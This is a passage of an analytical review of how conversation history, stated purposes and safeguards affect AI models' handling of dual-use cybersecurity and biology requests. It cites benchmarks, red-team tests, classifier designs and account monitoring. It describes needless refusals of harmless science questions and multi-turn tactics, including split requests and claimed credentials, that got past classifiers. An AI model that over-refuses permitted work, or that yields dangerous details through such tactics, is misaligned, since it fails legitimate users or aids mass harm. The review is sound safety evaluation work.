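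A model that recognises harm doesn't always refuse, so conversation history won't always make it more careful. In Jordan's study, models refused more often after a harmless question on the same topic, but the requests were for opinions. The closest matched experiment on technical help is in cybersecurity.

### The same request after different histories

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, built the benchmark 3R-Bench from 150 real questions on a public cybersecurity forum. Three experts chose 50 benign, 50 high-risk and 50 ambiguous requests. A request was ambiguous if the help could be used for good or harm, or if it was unclear whether the person had permission. The researchers gave the requests to eight models and counted four outcomes: compliance, refusal, a block by the provider's filters, and bounded assistance, which is a useful answer that leaves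 out the operational part.

In the main test, each model received the same 50 ambiguous requests, word for word, in three settings:

| Setting | Complied | Bounded | Refused | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 301 (75.3%) | 76 | 9 | 14 |
| After an apparent earlier refusal | 231 (57.8%) | 128 | 35 | 6 |
| After an apparent earlier acceptance | 324 (81.0%) | 57 | 7 | 12 |

The apparent refusal lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval: 12.0 to 23.0). Bounded answers increased twice as much as refusals, so an evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed most of the change.

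The 5.75-point rise after an apparent acceptance is less certain. In a repeat with 20 requests, five models and three answers per condition, the models complied 93.0% of the time when asked directly, 74.3% after a refusal and 90.0% after an acceptance. Compliance was again lower after a refusal than after an acceptance, but an acceptance did not raise it above the direct rate. However, a direct rate of 93% left little room for a rise, and in a smaller repeat with ten requests and all eight models, compliance was again somewhat higher after an acceptance than when asked directly. An earlier refusal clearly makes these models more careful, but an earlier acceptance has a small effect at most.

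### Precedent or intent

An apparent refusal adds no new facts about what the user intends, so the models were probably following a precedent in the transcript rather than inferring intent. Something similar happens with harmless questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that how reliably GPT-4o-mini declined to answer unanswerable questions changed little after a series of other unanswerable questions, but got worse after a series of answerable ones.

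After an apparent refusal, the models in 3R-Bench still complied with 397 of 400 benign requests, so precedent seems to matter mainly when a request is already borderline.

Yang and colleagues also tested dialogues that work through a task step by step, which could reveal more about its purpose. They used 75 of the requests, 25 from each risk group. Compliance fell from 74.2% when asked directly to 57.2% at the end of the dialogue, and from 78.0% to 39.0% in a smaller repeat. The decline was steeper for riskier requests:

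| Type of request | Complied directly, of 200 | Complied after dialogue, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 199 | 180 |
| Ambiguous | 144 | 99 |
| High-risk | 102 | 64 |

This pattern would make sense if the dialogue helped models recognise danger, but the models also withheld full help from 19 additional benign requests. The last message of the dialogue also differed from the direct request, so this comparison isolates the effect of the history less cleanly than the main test does.

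The whole fall in compliance came from three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 67 compliant answers out of 75 to 20, Claude Opus 4.6 from 72 to 37, and MiniMax M2.5 from 46 to 15. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra together complied 22 more times after the dialogue than when asked directly. They were also the only models whose direct requests the provider's filters blocked. The filters blocked 29 of those requests but none after the dialogue, when 14 of the 29 got a full answer. Most of the apparent rise in willingness therefore came from the change in filtering rather than from the models.

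The researchers searched the answers for references to the earlier dialogue. They found them in 54.3% of answers where a model had complied when asked directly but refused after the dialogue, and in 4.7% of answers where it complied both times. This difference is limited evidence that the history caused the refusals, because the figures were much closer in a second version of the dialogue (30.9% and 23.0%) and the researchers devised the search after seeing the results. A model's explanation of a refusal is also weak evidence of what caused it.

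GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, labelled all the answers. Experts reviewed 200 of these labels and confirmed them all, but they reviewed only labels from the direct requests and the precedent test, none from the dialogues.

### Biology questions that look dangerous

No one appears to have published a matched experiment of this kind in chemistry or biology. The effect may have the same direction in those fields, since following a precedent isn't specific to cybersecurity, but its size will probably differ because the starting refusal rates are so different.

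*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rates for 19 models with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein in the most sensitive group. Four Claude models refused over 90% of requests in the middle group and every request in the most sensitive group, where an earlier turn could hardly make them more careful.

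Additional caution would therefore fall mostly on the harmless requests, where refusal rates were already high for some models:

| Model | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, most sensitive group |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, while refusals in the most sensitive group were already at their maximum. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards. That is true on this test, but the test doesn't include attempts to defeat the safeguards, which a stricter filter might resist better.

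The researchers rate models by subtracting the first column from the second, which puts Grok 4.20 at the top. This is better than ranking by refusals alone, but it counts every refusal in the sensitive group as correct, even though those requests were framed as legitimate research and some may have deserved an answer. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and are mainly concerned with refusals that halt automated research.

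Models also needlessly refuse exam questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that 92.3% of the questions the model refused on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, covered basic science taught before clinical training, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. On a second test, the figures were 62.5% and 13.6%. Biology blocks are less common in early testing of Fable 5.2, so these results may overstate the problem for the newest model.

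Refusing harmless questions can still be the right policy if the danger is great enough. Suppose one person in 10,000 who sends a certain question intends mass harm. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if the expected harm from answering that person is more than 9,999 times the benefit of answering an ordinary user. This could easily be true of help that would bring someone closer to a weapon, but it can't plausibly be true of an exam question with a published answer, because the model adds almost nothing to what the person could already find.

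The benefit of refusing also depends on whether safeguards stop anyone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), safeguards did not meaningfully hinder novices on computer-based tasks with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Some models may therefore refuse students' questions while others still help beginners with work closer to the real concern. This is a reason to target refusals better, but not necessarily to reduce them.

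### What a stated purpose is worth

A user who gets a needless refusal will naturally explain why they are asking. A model would be much less useful if it ignored such explanations, though believing all of them would make it easy to deceive.

The evidential value of a claim depends on who makes it. By Bayes' rule:

odds of harmful intent after the claim = odds before × P(claim | harmful) / P(claim | legitimate)

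Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask a question intends harm, so the odds of harmful intent are 1 to 99. If 60% of harmful users and 60% of legitimate ones say they are researchers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The claim is then no evidence about intent, even if it helps the model work out what kind of answer the user wants.

A user's claim can be more credible if the rest of the conversation supports it. Someone who discusses a field competently for ten turns has given better evidence of expertise than someone who only names a job. But a skilled person who intended harm could provide the same evidence.

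Models' internal states reflect users' claims about their profession. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers added a profession to various questions. Nearly every profession produced a stronger internal signal of user expertise when it was relevant to the question than when it was not, although the model could not check whether the user held the job.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when users explain why they are asking. It paired 398 requests that look harmful with harmless purposes, listed the harmless information each user needed, and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. Depending on the model, first answers covered 10.5–37.6% of the listed information. Coverage was about 25–72% when a single message gave both the request and its purpose, and 37.0–75.2% over conversations in which the user clarified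 the purpose. The models could therefore have given more of this information at first, but withheld it because the purpose was unclear.

Explanations also came with more harmful answers. For every model, the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer was higher than the share of first answers that were harmful. The difference was 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

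These increases exaggerate the effect of clarification, because they compare whole conversations with single answers. Zheng and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user never clarified the purpose. Qwen3-Next-80B's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, still rose by 1.8 points in these conversations, compared with 2.4 with clarification. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.2 points without clarification and 0.6 with it. Clarification therefore seems to add some risk.

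The requests covered general subjects rather than biology in particular, and every simulated user was honest. The results are therefore good evidence that an explanation helps honest people, but they also imply that a dishonest user who wrote the same words would get the same answers.

In biology, stating a purpose may do very little to reduce refusals. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of their test with a system prompt that described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the harmless requests with this description and 41.7% with the original system prompt. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, although the paper describes them as non-overlapping, and the figures come from only 12 requests with five answers each. The increase may therefore not be real, but there is no sign of a decrease. Sonnet 4.6 refused every request about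 the more sensitive proteins with both prompts.

Most of these refusals came from filters outside the model, which may give little weight to the system prompt. A system prompt also differs from conversation history, so a user's explanation over several turns might have a different effect.

Models can also recognize a dangerous request from its content, even when the user hides or doesn't state its purpose. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of practical biology skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused one task on every attempt, even though the researchers had worded it to conceal the harmful aim.

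### Judging the answer instead of the person

A model that can't verify intent can give more weight to what its answer would enable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models had learned to comply or refuse largely based on the intent a request implied. One of them, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a blunter request for the same information.

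Safe-completion training teaches three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer when the details would be dangerous, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The model then learns by trial and error from a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. As an invented example, a complete answer with dangerous details might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model thus learns to be as helpful as it can without giving unsafe answers.

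Under this policy, if a user clearly expresses a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. Earlier turns can therefore make the model more careful, but a reassuring story should not lead it to give dangerous details.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk. In a comparison of two otherwise similar models, the training left safety about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is weaker evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Other models graded the answers, but human reviewers reached similar conclusions on a separate set of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

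The main risk is that a partial answer can reveal too much. In *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 models refused fewer than half of the most sensitive requests and gave hedged, partial help with at least a tenth of them. Weidener and colleagues didn't assess how dangerous that help was, which they note could range from a harmless redirection to full instructions with a disclaimer. Several general answers might also add up to a specific one over a conversation. Yuan and colleagues don't report how their results change with the number of turns, so it's hard to know how well the method handles this.

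Some alternatives keep the refusal, such as the method in *ALTSTEER*, which adds an explanation and constructive suggestions without changing which requests the model refuses. This is less useful to a researcher who needs the information, but it is also less likely to reveal it. A more troubling option is to give plausible but wrong answers, which often deterred participants in the novice study more than outright refusals did. This would be a bad policy for a public service, because most people who ask about biology have legitimate reasons and some would act on the false information.

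### Checking who is asking

Verified access establishes trust before a conversation starts. An organisation shows who it is and what it wants to do, and its researchers then get a less restricted service. Suppose that, in the earlier Bayesian example, vetting admits 60% of legitimate applicants and 1% of harmful ones. The odds of harmful intent are 1 to 99 among all applicants but 1 to 5,940 among those admitted.

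OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after a review that covers biosafety and security. The company says its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a tier for vetted organisations that use its mainline models, and asks applicants about their organisation and planned uses.

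OpenAI has a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for more advanced work. It announced the model in April as a research preview in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the conditions at launch, which included strong security controls and legitimate research aimed at improving human health. OpenAI also pays for access for some developers who work on pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models in a similar way.

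This is probably the best available answer for professional researchers, because an institution's record is much harder to fake than a claim in a chat. It does little for students, independent scientists and small laboratories that can't meet the conditions, who may need a model's help most. The 60% and 1% in the example are invented, and no developer appears to have published the real error rates of its vetting.

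Approval also applies to an organisation, while the danger depends on what each person does with the answers. An employee who misuses an approved account, or an outsider who steals one, would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user, so a mistake in vetting could do more harm than a mistake in a public chat. Verified access reduces the need to judge intent from a conversation, but someone still has to watch for conversations that don't fit the approved work.

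## Safeguards that judge the whole conversation

A company that watches for misuse has to decide how much text to examine at a time. A filter that reads a single message lacks context, just as a model does when it receives that message alone. Examining more text gives the filter more evidence, but it also costs more, intrudes further on privacy and includes more innocent material that the filter could wrongly flag.

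### Four units of judgement

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that may talk about bread in general but must not reveal the recipe for the bakery's signature loaf. The bakery could check four different amounts of text:

| Unit | What the safeguard reads | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "How long should I leave it?" | What "it" is, or what the chatbot will answer |
| Question with answer | The question, and "Forty minutes, somewhere warm" | Which loaf the answer is about |
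| Conversation | Earlier turns that mention the signature loaf | What the customer learned in other chats |
| Account over time | All the customer's chats this month | What the customer learned elsewhere |

When earlier turns make a question more specific, the dangerous information is in one answer. A safeguard can catch it by reading that answer with the conversation history. Sometimes the answer alone is enough, because a precise answer often names its subject. In Wang and colleagues' example of context, the models' answers discussed a specific toxin, so a filter that read only the answers might have caught them.

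Answers that are each harmless can also add up to something dangerous. The chatbot might mention the flour in one answer and the rising time in another, until the customer has the full recipe. To catch this, a safeguard has to read the answers together, which requires the whole conversation if they came from one chat and the account's history if they came from several. If the customer got some of the details from another company's chatbot, neither company has all the answers. Wang and colleagues' rates leave out this risk because they count only conversations with at least one catastrophic answer.

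### From text to a decision

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a safeguard that reads answers in context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built it to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final version works in four steps:

1. As Claude writes, a probe reads the model's hidden states at each token and scores them for harm. Like the hidden states themselves, the score can reflect earlier turns.
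2. The system keeps a running average of the scores.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate and more expensive classifier reads the exchange as well.
4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the rest of the answer if the result is too high.

The averaging keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer. The scores are log-odds, so positive numbers mean harm is more likely than not. If one token scores 20 and the fifteen around it each score −2, the average is about −0.6, and the answer continues.

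For step 4, the formula is:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, or a 46% probability of harm. The classifier's negative score, which indicates a harmless exchange, roughly offsets the probe's positive score, and whether the answer continues depends on the threshold.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every point in it. Two answers can share a harmless opening before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the points where the probe rates harm as most likely, so it can score the opening as harmless and still flag the answer if it later turns harmful.

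### What a threshold costs

A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations and flags more harmless ones. The balance depends on how rare harmful conversations are. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a safeguard has three possible settings:

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
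| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |

At the middle setting, the safeguard flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes. This happens because harmful conversations are so rare, and it would happen with any safeguard that makes even rare errors. Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches nine more harmful conversations but adds about 9,000 false alarms. That could be a good trade if the harm is mass death and a false alarm takes up a minute of someone's time, but a much worse one if each false alarm suspends an account.

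### Anthropic's classifiers

The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's chat application and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The answer classifier checked answers without seeing the prompts, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the prompt.

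Cunningham and colleagues replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer in its conversational context. They later added a first stage that needs little compute, and finally the probe. They paid testers to look for serious failures in each system, defined as methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Testers' queries | Serious failures | Real requests refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
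|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A probe greatly reduces computation because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. It needs roughly 20,000 times fewer operations per token than even a small separate classifier, and only about 5.5% of traffic went on to the second stage.

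The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older system's rate, the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries would have produced about 4.2 serious failures, and chance alone would give two or fewer about 21% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so there probably was a real improvement. But the later systems also used newer classifier models, and the protected models and some test questions changed too, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from reading answers in context.

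No tester found a single method that made the final system answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. This is encouraging, although Anthropic was testing its own product. With substantial effort, specialists outside the testing programme did find such a method against the earlier two-stage system.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% they measured for separate classifiers in the same study. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the system recorded what it would have blocked but didn't block anything. This rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, and the paper doesn't separate them.

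A low average refusal rate across all traffic can also hide a high rate for scientists. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of requests concerned biology and the system refused only those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that it refused 5% of biology requests.

The main results don't distinguish long conversations from single questions either. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a harmful answer got past the best probe in about 1.4% of cases. But the researchers cut the texts to 20,000 tokens, which is more than enough for ten ordinary turns but a small fraction of a recent Claude model's context window.

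### OpenAI's checks on accounts

OpenAI also judges some requests individually. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an OpenAI help page updated in July 2026, says an automated check may run before a response appears. The response continues if the check finds it safe, and otherwise the user may not get it.

In an earlier version of the page, from before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI listed two triggers for the checks: the content of the current request or response, and a high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that its systems classified as risky. The second trigger could temporarily lead to checks on every request from the account to two OpenAI models, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could lead to checks in ChatGPT and vice versa. OpenAI left the triggers and the account-level checks out of the July version,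 but didn't say there that it had ended them. Neither version includes detection or false-alarm rates.

The case for judging accounts is that building a weapon takes time. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI found that success would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. Repeated flags can identify a harmful user even if a safeguard misses most of their conversations. Suppose that a safeguard flags 30% of a harmful user's conversations and 0.1% of an ordinary user's, and that a company reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If flags are independent, the company would review 96% of harmful users and about one ordinary user in 900,000.

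But ordinary users differ, and a virologist whose work sets off the safeguard in 30% of conversations would also face review 96% of the time. Counting flags removes random false alarms but not systematic ones, which repeatedly affect the same people. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan complains that the checks block research questions and that their university has no institutional account through which to apply for verified access. Nobody has confirmed the story, but account-level checks would be expected to produce this kind of error.

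Acting on an account may also come too late. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which retells Wall Street Journal reporting, describes accounts that OpenAI suspended after users asked about such weapons. Some of these users had reportedly already received step-by-step guides. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because they feared blocking health researchers. Account reviews can limit what someone learns next but can't undo an answer already given, so they work best as a backup to a filter that stops dangerous answers as the model writes them.

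### What system cards report

Developers' system cards now describe some multi-turn tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's multi-turn behaviour was in line with its predecessor's, Opus 4.8, but that its answers tend to be longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. This matters for catastrophic information because, as the risk formula shows, more complete answers make a model more dangerous even if its refusal rate stays the same.

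The card also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat application improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The same model can therefore be less safe when another company builds on it without those instructions. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance, and reports overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

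These general statements don't include a failure rate for conversations about chemistry or biology, and they can't replace results on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. System cards can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) revised its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 to correct health-benchmark values and note updated alignment evaluations, so quoted figures should include the version date.

Outsiders could judge the effect of conversation history only if a model card gave chemical and biological results separately, by number of turns, with the filters on and off, and stated how many conversations the developer ran. Developers can publish these results without publishing the questions, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave the results out.

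### Adding up risk over turns

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a safeguard for conversations in which no single turn looks dangerous. It defines the problem with two scores, g for the risk of a turn on its own and G for the risk of the same turn given everything before it. In a harmful conversation, risk has accumulated if g stays below its threshold at every turn while G reaches its threshold at least once.

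The simplest version of G combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting subject. Accumulation measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about the people, organisations and places in the conversation. Compliance measures whether refusals are becoming less common.

G = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

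With scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, G is 0.425, just below the suggested warning level of 0.45. If the next answer raises accumulation to 0.5, G rises to 0.47 and triggers a warning, even though that answer adds only a little to the earlier ones.

This version barely worked. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns, half of them harmful and half harmless counterparts on the same topics. On the test set, the formula's AUROC was only 0.598, and it flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations at a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful ones. One reason is that drift responds to any change of subject, which is common in ordinary chats. Another is that accumulation relies on a program that recognises names, so a harmless conversation about famous scientists can score higher than a harmful one about a private person.

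A small neural network trained on the same signals reached an AUROC of 0.993. This fell to 0.829 when the researchers reworded the conversations, so the network had partly learned the wording of the templates. A variant trained to ignore differences between types of threat stayed at 0.919.

The harder test used a type of threat that was missing from the network's training data. For harmful requests split into harmless-looking parts, the steadier variant's AUROC was 0.259, even after training on four other types. That is much worse than guessing, because the variant rated the harmless twin as riskier about three times out of four. A safeguard needs to read the whole conversation to catch these split requests, but the network could recognise them only after training on examples of the same type.

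In the paper's main result, this variant caught every harmful conversation in the generated test set and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. But the researchers chose the threshold using those same chats, and the highest-scoring chat was only just below it. They also tested the networks on 750 harmful dialogues from CoSafe. A related network usually scored these higher than harmless conversations (AUROC 0.919), but it caught only 20.7% of them at the threshold set in advance. The paper calls the dialogues human-written, but Yu and colleagues produced them with GPT-4, so even this test gives little evidence about real users.

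The false-alarm figures aren't reliable either, because the text gives a rate of zero on ordinary chats for one version of the steadier network, but the table gives 60%. The study reports no separate results for chemistry or biology.

A simpler approach did better in the same study. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the full transcript, separated the generated conversations perfectly for about $0.0003 each. Qwen3Guard, a small open safety classifier, scored 0.992 on the generated conversations and 0.997 on the CoSafe dialogues. Llama Guard 3, another open classifier, fell from 0.996 on the generated conversations to 0.695 on CoSafe. Qwen3Guard's score is uncertain because the paper also reports that it flagged every ordinary chat at a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful dialogues, and the two figures can't both be right. Still, a general model that reads the whole transcript looks like a better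 starting point than a hand-built sum of signals. Accumulated scores may still be useful as a cheap first stage to choose which conversations the general model reads.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, aim to prove mathematically a lower limit on the chance that a conversation stays safe, even when someone chooses each message to make it fail. Wang and colleagues' certified bounds are on how often randomly drawn conversations go wrong.

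The basic argument is the repetition formula in reverse. If p is the chance of staying safe in the worst possible turn, then:

P(safe for k turns) ≥ p^k

With p at 95%, the guarantee is 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty. To improve on this, Liu and colleagues introduce safety persistence. They represent a conversation as a point in space, and its margin is its distance from the unsafe region. A system is persistent if, after any turn, the conversation has a probability of at least β of still being safe and having kept a fixed share of its margin. The guarantee for k turns is then β^k, which is better than p^k if β is greater than p.

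But β can't be greater than p if both are true worst cases. Every turn that keeps the conversation safe with enough margin also keeps it safe, so keeping it safe with margin can't be more likely than keeping it safe. In the experiments, β was 0.79 and p was 0.78 for one model, which is possible only because the researchers estimated β from samples. Persistence therefore can't provide the improvement the paper claims. A separate part of the method, which groups similar conversations and certifies each group, might still help, but its groups come from 500 safe conversations, and a hostile conversation may be unlike any of them.

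The guarantee also covers only messages that differ from a prepared message by a few characters, five in the main tests. This leaves out almost all the changes that matter, because conversation history affects answers through meaning, and a small edit can change the meaning more than a large one. Three edits turn "bread" into "beans", which changes the subject completely, while a polite rewording of the same question can take dozens.

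Even within that limit, the guarantees are modest. The best was for GPT-4o, at 55% for five turns and 32% for ten. In tests with a scripted multi-turn attack, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the model stayed safe in 78% and 62% of trials. The paper puts the margin of error at no more than 5 points, but with 100 trials per setting it is closer to 10 for rates near one half. The harmful prompts covered violence, illegal activities and hate speech, with no category for chemistry or biology. A developer couldn't use this certificate to show that a model is safe to release, though it does show which assumptions a useful one would need.

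### Privacy, memory and open weights

A safeguard that judges accounts has to keep some record of past conversations. Companies could store only risk scores, which reveal less than the text, but they would need the content, or at least a summary of it, to detect when several harmless answers are dangerous in combination.

People may also read the content. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated systems that work with human reviewers, possible suspension of accounts and, in egregious cases, reports to law enforcement. In the base-rate example, the middle threshold would send reviewers about 1,000 innocent conversations for every 90 harmful ones. A second automated stage before any person reads a conversation would protect privacy and save money. Companies should also limit how long they keep records, but misuse might take weeks or months, and a shorter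 limit would make the records much less useful for detecting it.

Some chat services let a model use details from a user's earlier conversations. A new chat may then begin with context that doesn't appear in it, and a safeguard that reads only the visible chat will have less information than the model. A safeguard should therefore read everything the model reads, including stored facts and summaries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports work on helping safeguards handle "cross conversation context" in cybersecurity, but that passage gives no comparable account for biology.

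People who download a model's weights can run it without any of these safeguards. Someone who runs the model on their own computer has no account for a company to review and can leave out any separate filter. A hosting service can add an open classifier such as Qwen3Guard, but the classifier covers only conversations that go through that service. Outside it, the remaining protection is what the developer built into the weights, which the user can also alter.

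## When a more specific answer means more real danger

A filter has to act on how an answer looks, because nobody can test the answer in a laboratory before the user reads it. Appearance is a poor guide to the danger, which also depends on the third factor in the risk formula, the chance that an on-target answer is correct and complete enough to help.

### Four meanings of "harmful"

Researchers use the word "harmful" for at least four different findings. The bakery chatbot that must not reveal the recipe for its signature loaf shows how they differ:

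| Finding | In the bakery | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model labels the text harmful | The answer looks like the secret recipe | The figures may be invented |
| An expert finds the text accurate | A baker confirms the times and temperatures | A beginner may not understand it |
| A novice can use the text | A beginner turns it into a sensible plan | The dough may still fail in their hands |
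| The novice succeeds in the physical world | The loaf comes out right | One loaf is a long way from a working bakery |

Each finding is harder to establish than the one above it, and far fewer studies try to establish it. Like most measurements of conversations, Wang and colleagues' rates of catastrophic answers are based only on the judge model's label.

### How well judge models agree with experts

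Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, compared a judge model with three specialists in chemical and biological safety. The specialists scored 50 answers for harm and 50 conversations for how well the tested model had avoided giving dangerous help. They did not see the tested model's name or the judge model's scores.

| Score out of 100 | Experts' mean | Judge model's mean | Rank correlation |
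|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in answers (higher is worse) | 42.0 | 60.4 | 0.63 |
| Safety of conversations (higher is better) | 58.7 | 82.5 | 0.78 |

The judge model rated the answers 18.4 points more harmful than the experts did, but it rated the conversations 23.8 points safer, so no single correction would fix its scores. For conversations, the gap was 17 points when the judge model rated them safe and 40 points when it rated them unsafe. For answers, the gap shrank as the experts' harm ratings rose.

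The three experts' scores agreed closely overall (0.91 for conversations and 0.85 for answers, where 1 is perfect agreement), although one expert was consistently stricter. Disagreement among them therefore doesn't explain these gaps.

An offset like this barely affects a ranking of models, but it can badly distort a failure rate. If a study counts every answer above 50 as harmful, it would count an answer that the experts score at 40, because the judge model would give it about 58. Jin and colleagues sensibly use their judge model only to compare models. Even those comparisons are unreliable when the differences are small, because the 95% interval for the correlation on harm runs from 0.38 to 0.79.

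These results show that a judge model can be wrong in either direction, and that 50 items and three experts are enough to find out. Any study that reports a rate of catastrophic answers could run such a check. The results don't show how far off Wang and colleagues' rates are, because their judge model was GPT-4o, while Jin and colleagues mainly used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and because a yes-or-no question about whether an answer reveals a fixed target is easier than a score out of 100.

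Newer judge models agree well with chemists on some tasks. In *ChemExplain* (2026), three of these models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated 600 chemistry exam questions on criteria such as whether each had one clear answer. Their average agreement with human experts was between 0.92 and 0.95. But they were rating how well the questions were written, which is very different from judging whether a procedure would work.

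Feasibility seems to be much harder for a model to judge. For *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), eight materials scientists reviewed 20 harmless procedures that models had written. GPT-4o's agreement with them on equipment and on feasibility was not statistically significant, even when the panel was narrowed to the three most confident experts. With only 20 procedures, the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. Still, a judge model's reliability matters most on feasibility, because feasibility separates a plausible plan from one that works.

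### A trial in a physical laboratory

The best evidence on physical success comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

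The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, so they had to work out for themselves what to do and which supplies to ask for. The models were the best that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered, with no safety classifiers running, so the first factor in the risk formula was probably close to 1. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

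The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models achieved this (5.2%), and five people without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, gives the rates for each task:

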